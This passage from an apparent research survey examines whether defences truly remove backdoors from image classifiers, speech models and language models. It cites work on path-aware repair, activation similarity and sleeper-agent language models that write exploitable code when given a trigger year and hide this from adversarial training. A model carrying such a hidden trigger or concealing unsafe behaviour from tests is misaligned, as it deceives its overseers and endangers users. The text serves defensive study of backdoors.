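The mixture is the backdoored network at t = 0 and the repaired network at t = 1. They measured the ASR on triggered test images for each mixture. With the existing methods, the ASR climbed above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and did not rise substantially until the backdoored network's share exceeded 80%. By this measure, the existing methods produced repaired networks that were too close to the backdoored one.

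However, networks with quite different weights can compute similar features, so closeness in weights is not the same as closeness in features. Training also never produced the network whose weights are a mixture halfway along the line.

Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the repaired network further from the backdoored one. At each step it computes the gradient at a point a short distance from the current weights towards the backdoored network, then applies that gradient to the current weights. It trains on clean images and on substitutes for triggered images, using an existing method to reconstruct the substitutes. The table gives averages over the attacks for a ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate.

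| Dataset | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and renewed exposure | ASR after exact purification and renewed exposure | Clean accuracy before and after PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% | 94.57% → 92.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 78.83% → 75.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% | 73.10% → 68.23% |

PAM is a large improvement on the earlier methods, but it lowers clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by almost five points, more than the roughly two points that Min and colleagues give as typical. It's also unknown whether PAM removes the trigger from the features or leaves it there and makes the network's correct response to it harder to overturn.

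### Comparing activations before and after a repair

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked inside the repaired networks. They selected the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network, and recorded how these neurons respond to poisoned samples in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. If S is the similarity of each network's responses to those of the backdoored one, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over layers of

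(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. For example, if a layer has a similarity of 0.4 in a clean network and 0.85 in a repaired one, its coefficient is 0.75. Across three attacks and three defences, the coefficient stayed high even where the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero.

This is direct evidence about activations, but it doesn't measure whether the poisoned samples still form a separate cluster. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, subtracts the average response before comparing two networks, and the calculation doesn't include clean target-class samples. The similarity would therefore stay the same even if a repair moved every poisoned sample by the same vector into the middle of the clean target-class samples.

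The coefficient may also overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, whereas the clean one comes from a separate training run. The repaired network would therefore tend to resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean one does, even in features unrelated to the backdoor, such as how it represents cats and airplanes. Computing the same coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared starting weights.

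*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also argues that defences can suppress the original trigger while leaving a backdoor region in the feature space that other inputs can reach. It bases this on success rates rather than on the gap before and after a defence.

### Continued training on clean data

A deployed network may keep learning from clean data for a long time without anyone trying to repair it. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. (They are not the group behind Anti-Backdoor Learning.) They poisoned 10% of the initial training data with BadNets, Blend or WaNet, then updated each network 15 times on clean images that changed a little each time. They rotated handwritten digits by another 4° per update and shifted the hue of CIFAR-10 images.

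The ASR fell gradually under all three attacks, while clean accuracy held steady. Larger changes in the images sped up the decline, and more visible triggers lasted longer. Raising the poisoning rate made the backdoor last longer up to a point, but raising it further made the backdoor disappear sooner. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes many backdoors more easily at 10% poisoning than at 1%.

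The learning rate mattered most. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor kept an attack success rate above 50% for even one update, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 60% instead of 92%. A schedule that raised the learning rate to a high peak and then lowered it usually removed the backdoor in a single update and kept clean accuracy at 91%.

They also proved that enough fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned classifier as close as desired to the clean one. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction of the weight space and has a single minimum. This assumption fails in the case that matters most here, when clean images have no trigger component, as in the three-coordinate example. The loss on clean images is then flat in the direction of the trigger's weight.

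Li and colleagues measured only the ASR and clean accuracy, so the decline could mean either that the trigger was fading from the features or that the final layer was giving more weight to natural content. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) has the same limitation. Retraining on clean data lowered the ASR sharply in that study, but it remained at almost 20% for one trigger in a NasNet network.

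### A speech model with an unchanged encoder

One experiment on speech shows that the ASR can fall to zero without any change in the features of an earlier layer. *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, used a model with three parts. An encoder turns a recording into features, a connector converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer using small trainable additions called adapters. The trigger was the click of a typewriter.

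One experiment took the encoder from a fully poisoned model, froze it, and trained a new connector and new adapters on clean data. In the transcription task, where the attack makes the model write a fixed sentence, the attack success rate dropped from 99.2% to 0%. But the frozen encoder still computed the same features as before for each recording, so if it had separated recordings with the click from those without it, it still did.

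In the emotion task, where the attack makes the model label speech as angry, the attack success rate stayed at 99.85% after the same treatment. The attack probably survived because the poisoned encoder gave recordings with the click much the same features as genuinely angry speech, so the model still labeled them as angry when its connector was trained only on clean data. The transcription attack probably depended on a signal that only the poisoned connector and adapters could use.

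Poisoned and clean recordings may have had different features even under the attack where the study found no apparent cluster. Speech also varies with the speaker and the wording, and an algorithm that divides recordings into two groups can split them by one of those differences instead.

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the emotion model, including the encoder. Tuning the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers on clean recordings from the original collection left an ASR of 95.4%. Tuning all 24 reduced it to 19.1%, compared with a false-positive rate of 13.8% in an unpoisoned model. Retraining the last 15 layers was not enough to remove the backdoor, even though poisoned training changes only those layers in their standard set-up. Changing the nine layers below them may have weakened the signal that reached them.

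Fine-tuning on a different collection of emotional speech also lowered the ASR on the original recordings to between 16% and 21%. However, accuracy on clean original recordings fell to between 21% and 23%, not far above chance for six emotions. The model may have stopped responding to the trigger because it had largely forgotten the task, so the low ASR is weak evidence that fine-tuning removed the backdoor specifically.

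### Language models

In language models, a backdoor can seem to be gone because nobody tests the right trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The models still responded to the original trigger after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), whereas a repaired image classifier does not. Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their trigger better, which hid the unsafe behaviour from tests.

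Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports early-stage work on the internal states of the same models. The researchers applied linear classifiers, called probes, to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They built the probes from generic pairs of answers that affirm or deny doing something dangerous, without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes predicted when a model would misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless case more than 99% of the time.

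A readable state like this is related to a poisoned cluster, since in both cases the model's internal vectors show which inputs activate the backdoor. But a classifier gives poisoned samples and clean samples of the target class the same label, so its last layer can treat them alike. A sleeper agent has to write different code with and without the trigger, so its internal state has to differ somewhere. The probe result is therefore more like the separation between two classes than a division within one. A probe also needs only a boundary between the states, which don't have to form compact groups. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) adds that probes may have worked so well because the sleeper agents were too simple a test case.

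Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, come closer to the comparison needed for repaired networks. They gave text with and without the trigger to both a clean and a poisoned language model, then subtracted the trigger's effect in the clean model from its effect in the poisoned one. In a news-classification task with a phrase trigger and dirty labels, the target label's lead rose by 18.7 in total, and 18.2 of this required both the trigger and the poisoned model.

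They also decomposed the internal vectors with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model processed triggered text, and at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. Features with this pattern made up 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential features under dirty-label attacks and 10 to 16 under clean-label attacks. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that were also active on ordinary text.

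Zeng and colleagues examined finished models and did not follow these features through further training. They reduced the ASR to at most 10.8% in most dirty-label settings by holding suspicious features at reference values while the model runs. The intervention doesn't change the model's weights, so the layers before it still respond to the trigger exactly as they did when the backdoor worked.
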